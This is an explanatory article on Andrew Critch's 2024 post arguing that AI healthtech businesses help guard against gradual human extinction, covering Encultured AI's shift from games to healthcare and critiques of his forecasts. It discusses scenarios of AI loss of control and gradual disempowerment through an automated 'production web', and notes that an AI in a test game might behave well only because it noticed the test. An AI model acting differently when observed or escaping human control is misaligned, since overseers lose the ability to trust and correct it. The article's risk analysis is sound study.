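# Andrew Critch's 2024 theory of change for working in AI healthtech

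## The post, its author and the company's move from video games to healthcare

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher who runs a healthcare start-up, expects AI to cause human extinction. He thinks people could gradually lose control of the economy even if AI systems obey their owners. He argues that strong industries serving humans help defend against this because they give businesses a stake in keeping people alive and well. He considers healthcare the best of these industries to build up, so he sells AI-assisted services to patients.

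Critch made the argument in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, a post on two web forums: LessWrong, whose members write mostly about reasoning and AI, and the Effective Altruism Forum. It first appeared on LessWrong on 12 October 2024 as *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. The web address and an audio version from 15 October still have that title. He has also edited the text. For example, an early aside about his forecast of AI progress used to begin with his years of study but now begins with a warning that he does not expect debate to change his mind. The post received 188 points, the net total of readers' votes, and 40 comments on LessWrong. Votes there measure interest at least as much as agreement, and some commenters rejected the argument outright.

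A theory of change is an account of the steps by which someone expects their work to lead to a result they want. Charities write them for donors. Critch needs one more than most people do, because helping a patient prepare for a doctor's appointment has no obvious connection to preventing extinction.

He addressed the post mainly to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. People in EA care a great deal about whether a problem is neglected, meaning that it receives little work relative to its importance, because one more person adds more to such a problem. So working on a somewhat smaller risk that almost nobody works on can be a better career choice than joining thousands of people already working on a grave one. Critch distinguishes a sudden loss of control over an AI system from a slow automation of the economy, and he thinks EA neglects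 the slow route. Both start from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI able to do essentially all the work that humans do. Critch does not define the term in the post, but he writes of systems that could "perform all aspects of human labor upon request".

### Critch's path to a company

Critch trained as a mathematician. He dates his work on the control problem, or how to keep advanced AI under human control, to 2012, when he began to build and finance a community of people aware of it. In 2015 and 2016 he did research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Around then he came to think that "multipolar" risks, which arise from many AI systems and many owners interacting, would be even more neglected than "unipolar" risks, which come from a single dominant system, because multipolar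 risks are harder to turn into concrete research problems.

He tried several approaches, including open-source game theory, which studies players, such as computer programs, that can read each other's code before they choose a move. From 2017 to 2021 he worked full-time at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, that studies how to make AI systems serve human interests. He still works there part-time. He also volunteers for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes grants to projects concerned with humanity's long-term survival.

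Critch writes with some regret that it took him most of the years from 2012 to 2021 to realize that he should be building businesses that grow by helping people. In 2021 he founded Encultured AI with Nick Hay, an AI researcher, and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype and a funder of AI safety work. Encultured is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company legally committed to a public purpose.

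### Six possible products

The company began with a plan for testing AI and had to find a product to fit it. In *Encultured AI Pre-planning, Part 1*, Critch and Hay (2022) described a platform on which researchers inside and outside the company could run safety experiments. A consumer product built on the platform would bring real users into the experiments, and they would know they were taking part.

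They also listed subjects that they thought AI safety research had missed. One was the softness of human bodies, which an AI system has to cope with when it looks after people. Another was the boundaries that living things keep, from cell membranes and skin to homes and national territory, which a helper should respect. They also included health, which can vary in cells, people, relationships and whole communities. Health was thus a research theme at Encultured before the company had a healthcare product. The company first built a physics engine, software that simulates how objects move and collide, in which people and AI agents could interact.

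The founders lacked human participants. A test of whether an AI system can fit itself to another agent's values is more informative when that agent is human. They first considered paying participants. Since they would have to make the experience tolerable anyway, they then asked why not offer something people valued for its own sake. *Encultured AI Pre-planning, Part 2*, dated 11 August 2022, compares six kinds of service on four criteria.

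"Safe growth" meant the company could follow market incentives and still end up serving its own goals. The data criterion concerned what the company could learn from its users. A field counted as geopolitically stabilizing if powerful states would not grow nervous when a rival got better at it. The last criterion was whether a product would allow tests of AI systems that assist creatures with bodies.

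| Service | Safe growth | Training data from users | Geopolitically stabilizing | Tests of physical assistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | Yes | Good source | Can be | In simulation |
| Healthcare | Yes | Hard to get, because of privacy rules | Yes | Yes |
| Agriculture | Perhaps | Weak source | Yes | Yes |
| Education | More difficult | Good source | Not particularly | No |
| Social media | Perhaps | Good source | Not particularly | No |
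| Therapy | Perhaps | Hard to get, because of privacy rules | Unclear | No |

Education looked like a poor choice partly because parents and states pay for it while people aged 5 to 25 use it, and partly because one state might see another's progress in AI teaching as a propaganda tool. Agriculture doesn't alarm anyone, but Critch and Hay saw no good way to get many people using a farming tool. Social media and therapy offered little chance to study how to help people with physical bodies.

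Healthcare was nearly the founders' first choice. They cared about it, and products such as prosthetics would have brought them into direct contact with the wellbeing of real people. Their one objection, which decided the choice in favor of video games, was that the bureaucracy around privacy laws made data hard to get. Video games did no better than healthcare on the other three criteria, and on two of them the answer for video games was qualified while the answer for healthcare was not.

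The founders were looking for a service whose users would not mind a lot of experiments. Their criteria did not include the survival of human industries in an automated economy, which is the main concern of the 2024 post.

### A game for testing AI

A week later the company announced its choice in *Announcing Encultured AI*. It planned to build a game world where many people had fun in many different ways, and then to let an experimental AI into it. The AI might spoil the fun by wrecking things in the game or, more subtly, by changing the players' culture in ways they disliked. Either result would suggest that the AI should not act on its own in the real world. If the game succeeded, the company hoped to challenge the leading AI labs to have their systems play it in a way that humans "end up endorsing".

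Players pay for a game only while they enjoy it, so the founders expected the search for revenue and the search for good test conditions to favor the same choices. They answered "Well, no" to the question of whether one can save the world by making a video game, and said they wanted to be one useful company among many.

Readers on LessWrong raised two kinds of doubt, one of which concerned the test itself. A commenter argued that if an AI realizes it is in a game, its behavior there gives no reason to expect the same behavior outside, and that a game open to the public could hardly hide this from the AI. A small group of expert players might keep the secret but would produce too little data. The objection weakens good results more than bad ones, because an AI may behave well only because it has noticed the test, while one that ruins the game is still cause for worry.

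The other doubt was whether the founders could make a game at all. One reader, who had been on several small teams that failed to make one, complained of hearing a lot about the AI and nothing about what players would do. The reader saw about an 80% chance that the founders would be shocked by the difficulty and "give up within a year", and suggested that they build AI for existing studios instead. The team did include a developer who had worked on *Unreal Tournament* and spent 12 years at the game company Valve. The reader admitted to having missed this, but still had no idea what the game was about.

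### The move to healthcare

Encultured gave up the game, though the date is uncertain. Chase Carter, a LessWrong user, commented under the announcement "2 years later" that the company seemed to have turned to healthcare, so the change came before roughly the second half of 2024. The 80% forecast was right that the founders would stop, but nobody has said publicly whether they stopped within the year or whether the difficulty of making games was the cause.

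Carter asked for a postmortem on how the project ended, and asked whether another team should take up the idea or even the company's designs and prototypes. The thread shows no reply. LessWrong's *Encultured AI (org)*, the forum's page about the company, lists four posts by Critch and Hay, all from 2022. Its description, last edited in December 2024, still gives the testing platform as the company's main strategy. The founders appear never to have published a postmortem.

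They said little about their reasons, and part of it comes second-hand. Sailor Sega Saturn, a user of another forum, quoted passages from the company's blog to mock them, and saw the move as a grab for American healthcare money. In those passages, the company says it had considered healthcare "a likely next step for us after gaming". It also describes a vision for 2027 and beyond, "artificial general healthcare", meaning technology that could repair damage in cells, organs, individuals and perhaps groups of people. The idea is that the theory needed to treat an auto-immune disorder, in which the body attacks itself, may resemble that needed to mend a breakdown in a society. This is consistent with what Critch and Hay wrote under their own names in 2022 about health at many scales.

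In the 2024 post, Critch presents the move as another step in his long search for a way to address multipolar risk, which went from game theory to "video game environments tailored to include caretaking relationships" to healthcare in the real economy. This is a coherent account of his motives, but it omits what happened to the game and why the obstacle of 2022 no longer mattered. An outsider also cannot tell how much the argument about human industries led the company to healthcare, and how much it came to support a move that was already attractive for other reasons. The argument may be sound either way, but the company's history is weak evidence for it.

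### What HealthcareAgents does

The healthcare business trades mainly as HealthcareAgents. Its website was vague, so David Hornbein, a LessWrong reader, asked Critch what the company did for an actual patient. Critch answered that a patient can hire the company to collect their medical records in one place, research a health question, and help them prepare good questions for a doctor's appointment based on that research. The staff use AI tools for this and develop them as they go. Afterwards the patient can have the data deleted or come back with another question. Critch compared the service to Picnic Health, which he said matches patients with clinical trials, and described his own company as offering more general research and advocacy. Another reader, who had skimmed the business proposal, added that the AI agents would also advise doctors on what to ask their patients.

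Critch also said that the company does all this without training AI on sensitive patient data. In 2022, he and Hay had ranked healthcare second because of its drawbacks as a source of data. Those drawbacks matter much less to a business that does not train on medical records. The company still has to handle the records with care, but it can serve patients without first solving the data problem.

The 2022 plan included a consumer product largely because its users would supply experiments and data for AI safety research. A service that leaves patients' records out of training loses part of that benefit, although the company could still learn by observing where its tools help or fail. In his reply to Hornbein, Critch describes an advocacy service for patients but doesn't mention outside researchers or safety benchmarks.

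By 2026 the business still looked small and unsettled. In March of that year, Encultured AI's online *Client waitlist form for patients & clinicians interested in AI-assisted healthcare* invited people to register for patient advocacy or clinician support. The company mostly served clients in the United States and said it might expand elsewhere. It was also still trying out names in its advertisements. Common ones included HealthcareAgents and BayesMed, and rarer ones included CureWith, HealthyWith, HealWith and MedThrough.

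Critch also has a product outside healthcare, theMultiplicity.ai, which he counts as part of his full-time work along with Encultured and HealthcareAgents. According to *theMultiplicity.ai*, its entry in G2's software directory, users put one question to AI models from several companies and get a combined answer, with a summary of where the models agree and disagree. Plans start at $5 a month.

Little else about the company is public. Neither Critch nor Encultured seems to have released figures on patient numbers, revenue or the service's effect on health.

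## The risk the post describes: an economy that stops serving people

Critch puts humanity's chance of surviving the development of AI at about 15%. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he divides the other 85% between two risks. One is loss of control, after which humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The other, which he thinks is more likely, is what he calls industrial dehumanization, the gradual automation of industries until the economy neither needs nor serves humans.

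### The forecast

In October 2024, Critch gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2025 and an 80% chance of arriving before the end of 2029. AGI did not arrive in 2025, and as of December 2026 the end of 2029 is still three years away.

He divides the probability of what follows like this:

| Outcome | Probability | Most likely point of no return | Death of the last humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction through loss of control | 35% | Before 2030 (28 of the 35 points) | Before 2040 |
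| Extinction through industrial dehumanization | 50% | 2030 to 2040 (40 of the 50 points) | 2040 to 2050 |
| Survival | 15% | | |

Critch calls the 50% "additional", so it covers only futures in which humanity has got past the danger of losing control. Those futures have a total probability of 65%, so the chance of extinction through industrial dehumanization, given that humanity survives the first danger, is 50/65, or about 77%. If someone removed the danger of losing control entirely and the 77% stayed the same, humanity's chance of survival would rise only from 15% to about 23%.

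These numbers are far above what most AI researchers give. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports on a 2023 survey that asked researchers for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). That paper also reports that people who chose to attend a Harvard event on the subject averaged 50.5% on a similar question before the event. Both questions included permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, while Critch's 85% is for extinction alone, so the gap between his estimate and theirs is larger than these figures show.

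Critch presents his percentages as personal judgments and shows no calculation behind them, so the case for the 50% depends on how convincing his account of the process is. He also asks readers to treat the 85% as a forecast they can help change.

### How industries could close the loop

Critch sorts industries by whom they serve. His "machine economy" consists of industries needed to make and maintain machines: mining, materials, real estate, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight. The "human economy" consists of industries that serve humans but not machines, such as healthcare, agriculture, education and entertainment. Because machines need electricity, a power company belongs to the machine economy even though hospitals also depend on it.

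Mines and factories now depend on people as workers and customers. Automation could remove the need for human workers. Businesses would no longer need human customers either if automated mines sold to automated factories, and the factories built equipment for mines, power stations and freight companies. These businesses could grow without selling anything to people. Critch expects the machine economy to flourish in these conditions while the human economy languishes. In this scenario, people eventually die from pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or some combination of them.

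Critch (2021) told this story earlier in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which imagines software that helps managers make decisions and turns out to do nearly all of their work. Companies that don't use it fall behind. Automated companies negotiate faster, and over time those in materials, real estate, construction and utilities join with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.

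For a long time this looks like good news. Goods become very cheap, and workers who lose their jobs get generous retirement packages. Regulators can't follow the transactions, and courts find no harm to consumers because prices are so low. By the time people agree that the companies are pursuing goals incompatible with human survival, they depend too much on the companies' facilities to shut them down. Humans then run out of farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines don't need.

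Critch tells the story several times with different details but the same ending. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up, and countries with loose rules boom until stricter countries relax theirs or lose importance. He calls this kind of story a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends toward the same result whoever carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. In the economy, competition to produce keeps the process on course, so fixing or closing a single company would not stop it.

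Two years later Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, a classification of the ways AI could harm whole societies, put the production web under "diffusion of responsibility". Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley. The heading covers harms for which no single group is accountable. They break the process into four steps:

1. AI spreads while it is helping its users.
2. Competition pushes institutions to hand control to AI, because automated companies work faster and prefer to deal with other automated companies.
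3. People fail to agree on when, and how far, to slow down or stop.
4. Once the loop has closed, the companies in it have no commercial reason to protect people, and eventually they do harm.

Even the best ending they describe, in which people manage to shut the web down, brings decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine.

They also give a real case of harm without a culprit, the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading programs from many companies interacted in a way that wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. People stepped in afterward and reversed the damage. The crash shows that automated systems can produce a result none of their owners wanted, but it was brief and reversible, whereas the production web would have to be lasting and irreversible. The stories make the process conceivable but give little reason to think it is 77% likely.

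### People who would accept it

Nobody in the production web stories wants humanity to end. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the classification in TASRA does not depend on whether humans take part in causing a catastrophe, or how many do. Such people are central to Critch's 2024 post, in which he expects extinction because "a significant but increasingly powerful fraction of humans" will be okay with it.

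Critch calls their attitude successionism, which means accepting that machines will replace humanity within our lifetimes. A successionist expects AI to become a new species that leads to human extinction, and accepts both outcomes. Believing only that AI will become a new species doesn't make someone a successionist.

Critch lists six attitudes that can lead there. Selfish or tribal people, whom he compares to tobacco companies, may reason that they will die anyway and use powerful machines for their own or their group's goals at everyone else's expense. Shortsighted people pursue a near-term goal and neglect what comes after, like oil executives who take no action on global warming. Misanthropes think humanity deserves to end, perhaps because of what it has done to other species. Some transhumanists, who want to use technology to move people beyond their present form, would sacrifice humanity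 for that future. Others might make the sacrifice for an artificial romantic partner, or because they see AI systems as humanity's children. People with these different motives can work together without revealing which one they hold.

The shortsighted executive doesn't fit the definition well, since he may not foresee extinction. Counting people like him would greatly raise any estimate of how many people the definition covers, because far more people neglect the distant future than knowingly accept extinction.

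Critch expects 1% to 10% of all humans to tolerate the dehumanization of the economy and gain power from it until they die too. Separately, he thinks that more than 1% of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10%, are already okay with causing extinction in pursuit of other goals. He bases the estimate for developers on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom told him that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive.

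Such conversations are good evidence that some people who build AI hold this attitude, but poor evidence of how common it is. Critch did not choose his colleagues at random or report what he asked them, and people will say things in conversation that they would never act on. The 2023 survey of researchers can't show how common the attitude is either, because its questions on extinction were about how likely it was, not whether it would be acceptable.

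The word "successionism" has spread since 2024, and its meaning has narrowed. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit treats it as a family of ideologies. He argues that the risks of AI are painful to think about, and that ideas that present humanity's replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable will spread because they relieve the pain. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025 on building a "worthy successor" to humanity. When a former member of Congress told the audience that he wanted AI to remain a tool, the organizer told him this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

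*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) also reports that such ideas are gaining momentum, but it apparently relies on the Vox article, so it adds little independent evidence. It notes that some successionists explicitly oppose human suffering and destruction. These later accounts cover only people with a vision of the future. Critch also counts the selfish and the shortsighted, who may well be the larger group.

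### Why obedient AI does not remove the risk

Many safety researchers work on making AI systems do what their users want. Critch welcomes this work because it reduces the danger of losing control. But an obedient system owned by a successionist does what the successionist wants, so its obedience won't protect people if the owner doesn't care whether humanity survives.

Obedient AI may fail to protect people even when its owners care. Readers of the 2021 story asked why a company would keep expanding while its own shareholders ran out of food, if its AI was serving them faithfully. Critch answered that a board would at first consult regularly with its automated chief executive, then tell it to consult less because the meetings were slowing the company down. The AI might warn that its decisions would drift from what the board wanted, and the board would tell it to go ahead. All the boards would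 prefer that everyone slowed down, but they would fail to reach an agreement.

The 50% estimate depends heavily on how much it costs to look after people, which nobody has measured. One reader argued that a rich automated economy could preserve human values at very little cost, so companies that did so would hardly fall behind. Critch agreed about the long run, but thought that early in the race, companies with no aim beyond acquiring resources would have enough of an advantage to win. A modest tax or a treaty might cover a small cost, but any country that pays a large one risks losing ground to one that doesn't.

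### Would something else kill people first?

One commenter on *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* expected some use of powerful technology to end humanity before the slower process of industrial dehumanization could, even if people nominally kept control of AI. The commenter reasoned that technology strong enough to run the whole economy would also be strong enough to kill everyone quickly, by design or by accident, and that attack would probably be much easier than defense.

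Critch replied that no future counts under both of his routes. If AI escapes control and then builds an economy without people, he counts that as loss of control, part of the 35%. The 50% covers only futures without a loss of control. He also agreed that extinctions completed within the next decade would mostly come from loss of control. But his forecast runs to 2050, and a process that becomes unstoppable in the 2030s can take until then to kill the last people.

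This answers the worry about adding the two figures, but it is a weaker answer to the worry about weapons. Suppose humans remain in control of their AI and a small group uses it to make a pathogen that kills everyone. That is neither a loss of control nor a gradual surrender of the economy. Critch's forecast assigns it no probability, since 35%, 50% and 15% add up to 100%. He does include armed conflict among the effects of industrial dehumanization, but only where people have gradually ceded control to AI. Anyone who thinks deliberate misuse is a serious danger has to take its probability from one of his three figures, most obviously the 50%, because misuse could happen before the slow process finished.

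Another reader was more hopeful, arguing that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold most of the world's economic and political power. They lack agreement that extinction is coming and on which policies would prevent it. AI could help them reach that agreement, and if AGI is around for many years before extinction, they will have time to use it this way.

This is a strong objection to the part of the argument that relies on successionists. Critch says their share of power will grow as the economy automates, but he doesn't explain how 1% to 10% of people would overcome the governments and armies of the rest. The objection is weaker against the production web, where a country whose citizens all oppose extinction may still loosen its rules to keep up with a neighbor. The failure to agree is already one of the four steps. Better knowledge of the danger would help, but each country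 would also need some assurance that the others would hold back.

### An economy that nobody meant to lose

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue for this risk without relying on successionists. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human labor and thought to function. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI does the work, most people lose their wages and the influence they had because their work was needed.

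Competition drives the change, because companies that insist on close human oversight lose to those that give AI more authority. People stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which makes the switch to AI more necessary. Governments begin to rely on taxes from AI profits and have less reason to listen to citizens, as already happens in some states that rely on oil revenue.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that having the state share out the wealth would move the problem elsewhere, because people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. They distinguish a milder outcome, in which people stay rich but lose their influence over the economy, from a severe one, in which people can't afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. They think extinction could plausibly follow but don't estimate how likely it is.

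*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also classifies the gradual route as unintentional and as the product of many interacting systems. The argument is easier to defend in this form because it doesn't depend on an estimate drawn from private conversations. If competition alone is enough to drive the process, most of the danger would remain even if every successionist changed their mind. Successionists would mainly weaken an attempt to stop the process once others had recognized it.

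Both versions depend on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption these scenarios share. Critch's version also depends on machines that can dig, build and haul as well as people, because most of the machine economy is physical work. A long stall in robotics would keep people necessary and make his dates too early, even if AI could do every office job.

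### What figures from 2026 can show

Kulveit and colleagues propose detecting disempowerment by tracking the share of national income that goes to labor and, separately, the share that goes to AI. Healthcare employment and the share of the world's memory chips used in AI systems more closely match Critch's division between a human economy and a machine economy.

A rise in health employment in 2026 would show that healthcare still needs workers and that someone is paying them. A fall would be harder to interpret, because AI might be taking over paperwork while patients received more care than before. By Critch's definition, a fully automated hospital that treated people well would still belong to the human economy.

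If AI systems take a growing share of memory chips, data center builders are outbidding phone and personal computer makers for a scarce resource. This resembles, on a small scale, the competition for land and energy in the severe outcome. But a chip in a data center may be helping a patient find a doctor. We would need to know who was paying for the computation and what they wanted from it to tell whether the chip was part of an economy that serves people.

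The timing is a bigger obstacle. Critch places most of the risk between 2030 and 2040, after the arrival of AGI, and in the production web story life gets better for most people before it gets worse. In a simple model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow and then collapse shortly before automation is complete. An abundance of health jobs in 2026 therefore doesn't rule out extinction by 2050, and a shortage of chips for phones doesn't show that people will lose control. A better test will be possible only once companies can run without human workers, when it will become clear whether people can still make those companies change course.

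## How businesses that serve people are meant to protect them

In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch sees three ways to keep the economy serving people. He hopes for social movements that celebrate humanity and help people enjoy being alive. He wants governments to require human involvement in industry, for example so that somebody is accountable for a company's actions. He also wants business trends that strengthen the human economy, which for him includes environmental restoration.

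Critch thinks all of these help and may all be necessary, but he focuses on business because he considers it more neglected and potentially more powerful. Successful businesses of this kind would have their own reasons to campaign for rules that keep humans involved and to support events that celebrate people.

Critch expects the owners of companies that grow by helping people to lobby for policies that keep people alive and well, because their businesses need customers who are alive and able to pay. He also expects these companies to use AI to do more for their customers. If enough companies do this, he thinks humanity as a whole will become capable enough to keep pace with AI. He wanted human industries to secure their share of the gains within about five years of October 2024.

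Critch calls the goal regulatory capture by humanity. The term usually describes a failure, such as banks persuading their regulator to write rules that suit them. Critch wants humanity to be the special interest, with rules that favor it over machines. He writes that this would take global coordination and that the priority given to human industries would have to be permanent.

### The case for business

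Critch thinks the effective altruism movement is fixated on government and technical work. He had little to do with it for about six years, partly because it preferred charities and policy to useful products. He would like more of its young members to start companies that grow by helping people, rather than by hurting them as illegal arms dealers do, or social media companies that profit from turning people against each other. The Survival and Flourishing Fund now makes grants to for-profit companies without taking a share.

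His main evidence for the power of business is OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. He writes that "ChatGPT-4", apparently the version that ran on the March 2023 model GPT-4, had far more impact on AI policy than everyone who had been writing reports to raise awareness of AGI. Most people find their own experience more convincing than an argument. A popular product also creates common knowledge, because everyone has seen what it can do and knows that others have too. This makes it easier for people to act together.

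ChatGPT is good evidence that a product can quickly draw attention to a subject, but weaker evidence about what people will do with that attention, since it also set off a rush of investment in AI. People also learned about chatbots from ChatGPT by using one. Someone who uses AI to prepare for a doctor's appointment learns that it can be useful to patients, but doesn't experience an economy that has stopped needing people. To influence policy on that subject, a healthcare company would also have to lobby.

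Critch believes current AI models can do a huge amount of good. He also believes that the more problems people solve with them, the less desperate they will be for a superintelligence to solve everything, and the less reason they will have to take risks to get one. Some people worry that useful products "feed" the AI industry by demonstrating its benefits, but Critch thinks this draws too harsh a boundary between humanity and AI.

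That could happen, but so could the opposite. A patient who manages a disease with help from today's AI may become more eager for an AI that can cure it. Critch offers no evidence about which effect is larger. One small company makes little difference to the AI industry, but he is asking many people to found such companies, so their combined effect matters.

A reader also doubted that business is neglected, since many people outside EA already work in it. Critch's claim is about EA, where it may well be true, but the objection still matters because he relies on commercial interest to protect people, and hospitals and drug companies already have that interest. One more start-up adds little if commercial interest is enough. Otherwise, founders need a further reason to defend humanity, and Critch would have to explain how they would keep to it under pressure from investors and competitors. A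 new company could still matter by bringing AI into healthcare faster than existing ones.

### Customers who can pay

Businesses have no commercial interest in people who can't pay them. Today patients pay for care out of their wages, directly or through insurance and taxes. If AI takes over most work, many patients will need another source of income, such as investments or payments from the state.

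Healthcare companies might then become useful allies. They would lose their customers if the state stopped paying, so they would have good reason to lobby for public health spending and perhaps for a basic income. But lobbying helps only while the government has money to spend and some reason to listen, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that reason to weaken.

Wanting living customers is also different from wanting humans to stay in charge. A hospital with no human employees would still need patients. One reader, explaining Critch's view to another, wrote that AIs might eventually run healthcare while it still served human goals. The owners of such a hospital could lobby equally hard both for policies that keep patients alive and against rules that require human doctors.

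The doctors themselves have a much more direct interest in those rules. Another reader suggested building on this by expanding "credentialism". The law already reserves certain tasks for qualified accountants, auditors, lawyers and doctors, and governments could reserve more for people with credentials that machines can't hold. The reader argued that people at the top of organizations have always kept control without doing most of the thinking, so a human could stay in charge of work done mainly by AI. The reader admitted that this would hurt short-term growth and be far from a perfect safeguard.

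Credentialism makes the lobbying more plausible, because professionals fight for their jobs. It also shifts the argument from the interests of companies that need customers, where Critch starts, to those of workers who don't want a machine to replace them.

### Keeping power without force

In a comment on *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, a reader asked how humanity could maintain its regulatory capture without economic, political or military power to enforce it. Critch answered that it couldn't, and that humans must, almost by definition, keep some economic or political power over machines to avoid extinction. He plans to preserve power that people already have, including the power of industries that care for them.

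He gave healthcare as an example because people are its end consumers and so have some final influence over what it does, at least in what he calls the "healthy parts" of the industry. He expects the work of preserving this influence to combine technology with social change, and industry to do or lobby for much of it. He thinks this combination will have more effect than purely technical work, such as better algorithms, or purely social work, such as legislation, and again gave ChatGPT as an example.

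The reply is circular as an explanation of how human power would last, because people would need power to sustain the industries that are supposed to preserve it. It makes more sense as advice about timing. People still control governments, armies and nearly all property, and they could use this control to pass laws and build institutions that would be hard to undo later. Some laws outlast the power of the people who wrote them, but only if other people keep enforcing them, and Critch doesn't say who would do so against companies much richer than any hospital.

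Patients' influence as consumers is also limited. In the United States, an employer often chooses the insurer, and the insurer decides which treatments to pay for. Patients can change doctors more easily than they can change employers or insurers. A service like Critch's could give patients a little more influence over their own care, but not over the economy.

### Growing as fast as the machines

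Another reader argued that machines' ability to scale up "quickly makes anything human-specific tiny and easily ignorable in comparison", including human industries. In this view, people survive only if those who control the scalable machines, or the machines themselves, choose to share the benefits. The reader added that if technology could copy human minds into computers, most medicine for human bodies would become unnecessary.

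The argument about scale is strong because the number of people limits the demand for healthcare. A hospital can improve its care, but it can't treat more patients than there are sick people. Factories that sell equipment to other factories have no such limit. Suppose the human and machine economies start out equal in size, and the human economy grows by 5% a year while the machine economy grows by 30%. After ten years, the human economy has grown by about 63% but makes up only about 11% of the total. After twenty years, its share is below 1.5%.

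People in this example are still much richer than they were at the start. They could stay healthy with a small share of the economy, because keeping eight billion people healthy doesn't require half of an enormous one. But machine industries might outbid people for land and energy, or might have so much political influence that no government protected people's access to land and energy. A reader raised the first possibility, suggesting that AI-run industries would take so many resources that none would be left for healthcare, even if nobody had automated healthcare.

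Critch hopes that human industries can keep pace with the machine economy, but the political part of his plan seems to matter more. Human industries don't need to grow that fast if the law secures what people need to live. If the law doesn't, rapid growth in healthcare won't help much, since hospitals have to buy electricity and land in the same markets as everyone else.

One reader who supported the post suggested a way to make the growth favor people. The reader argued that the human economy is more complex than an economy of machines serving machines would be, so AI that can combine knowledge from many places should help the human economy more. Examples include methods for learning from private data without collecting it in one place, and better search across languages, especially those with little text online. The reader called the conclusion tentative. It is at least specific enough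 to guide research, but a mining company could use many of the same tools, and the argument depends on the human economy remaining the more complex of the two.

### The surviving 15%

Critch says he is most motivated to raise humanity's 15% chance of survival, or to stop it from falling. A reader asked what the surviving worlds would look like and whether people in them would eventually build a superintelligence that shared human values, but Critch seems not to have answered.

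The question matters because his goal of permanent priority for human industries could mean that people own and direct the machine economy, or only that they live comfortably beside one they can't influence. The reader who asked about enforcement suspected that even a successful plan would leave humanity with no more than "the Earth as a retirement home". That would count as survival in Critch's forecast, but it might not last, because people would depend on whoever controlled the resources that supported them.

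Another reader thought people could only slow the growth of AI, and proposed enhancing some humans so that they could keep up. The reader expected a short period of people with built-in technology, followed within a few years by fully digital humans. Most people would choose to remain as they are, and would be at the mercy of the enhanced humans and the AI. Critch doesn't object to people changing themselves this way, as long as nobody sacrifices the rest of humanity for it. But the reader's proposal gives up the ability of ordinary people to look after their own interests, which Critch's plan is supposed to protect.

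Some readers found the whole plan too vague to judge. One offered to bet that working it out in concrete detail would reveal a flaw, and called the balance between human and machine industries "a suspiciously high level of abstraction".

One reviewer judged the post more harshly in the winter of 2025–26, during LessWrong's annual review, which covered posts from 2024. The reviewer had not believed the theory of change in 2024 and still didn't. The post "doesn't really make a full case for it", the reviewer wrote, and probably hadn't convinced anyone to work on the problem for the right reasons. The reviewer allowed that it might convey Critch's own perspective well, and that people might yet worry about these risks in five to ten years. This reviewer was one of 94 people who wrote reviews that year, while 363 voted, according to *voting results for the 2024 review*. But the complaint is fair,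 because Critch says what he wants human industries to achieve and much less about how they would win against richer opponents.

### Doctors, therapists and AI in three states

Healthcare is one of the biggest spenders on lobbying in Washington, which supports Critch's belief that the industry can influence policy. But hospitals, insurers, drug companies and doctors often lobby against each other, mostly about prices and payments. Recent disputes over AI in healthcare give a better idea of what these groups want when a machine could do a professional's work.

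California's SB 1120, which the governor signed in September 2024, allows health insurers to use AI when they review whether a treatment is medically necessary. But only a physician or another qualified professional may refuse, delay or change the treatment on those grounds. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, sponsored the bill. The law is the kind of rule Critch wants from governments, and an organization from the human economy helped get it passed. However, the insurers it restrains also depend on living, paying customers.

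Illinois went further in August 2025, when it banned AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions. Licensed professionals may still use it for administrative work and some other support. The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers backed the law. Many social workers are therapists, so they had a professional interest in it as well as a concern for patients, and an outsider can't easily separate the two. Critch's plan doesn't need them to be separate, and would work better if people could protect humanity by protecting their own jobs. But these motives could conflict if AI therapy became cheaper and better than human therapy, because the law would then protect therapists but harm patients.

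Utah has moved in the opposite direction. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* that the state was the first in the US to let an AI chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor. The chatbot, made by Doctronic, can renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. State and federal laws technically don't allow this, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah officials waived the requirements, and the federal Food and Drug Administration signaled that it didn't plan to intervene. The state's medical board wanted the pilot halted.

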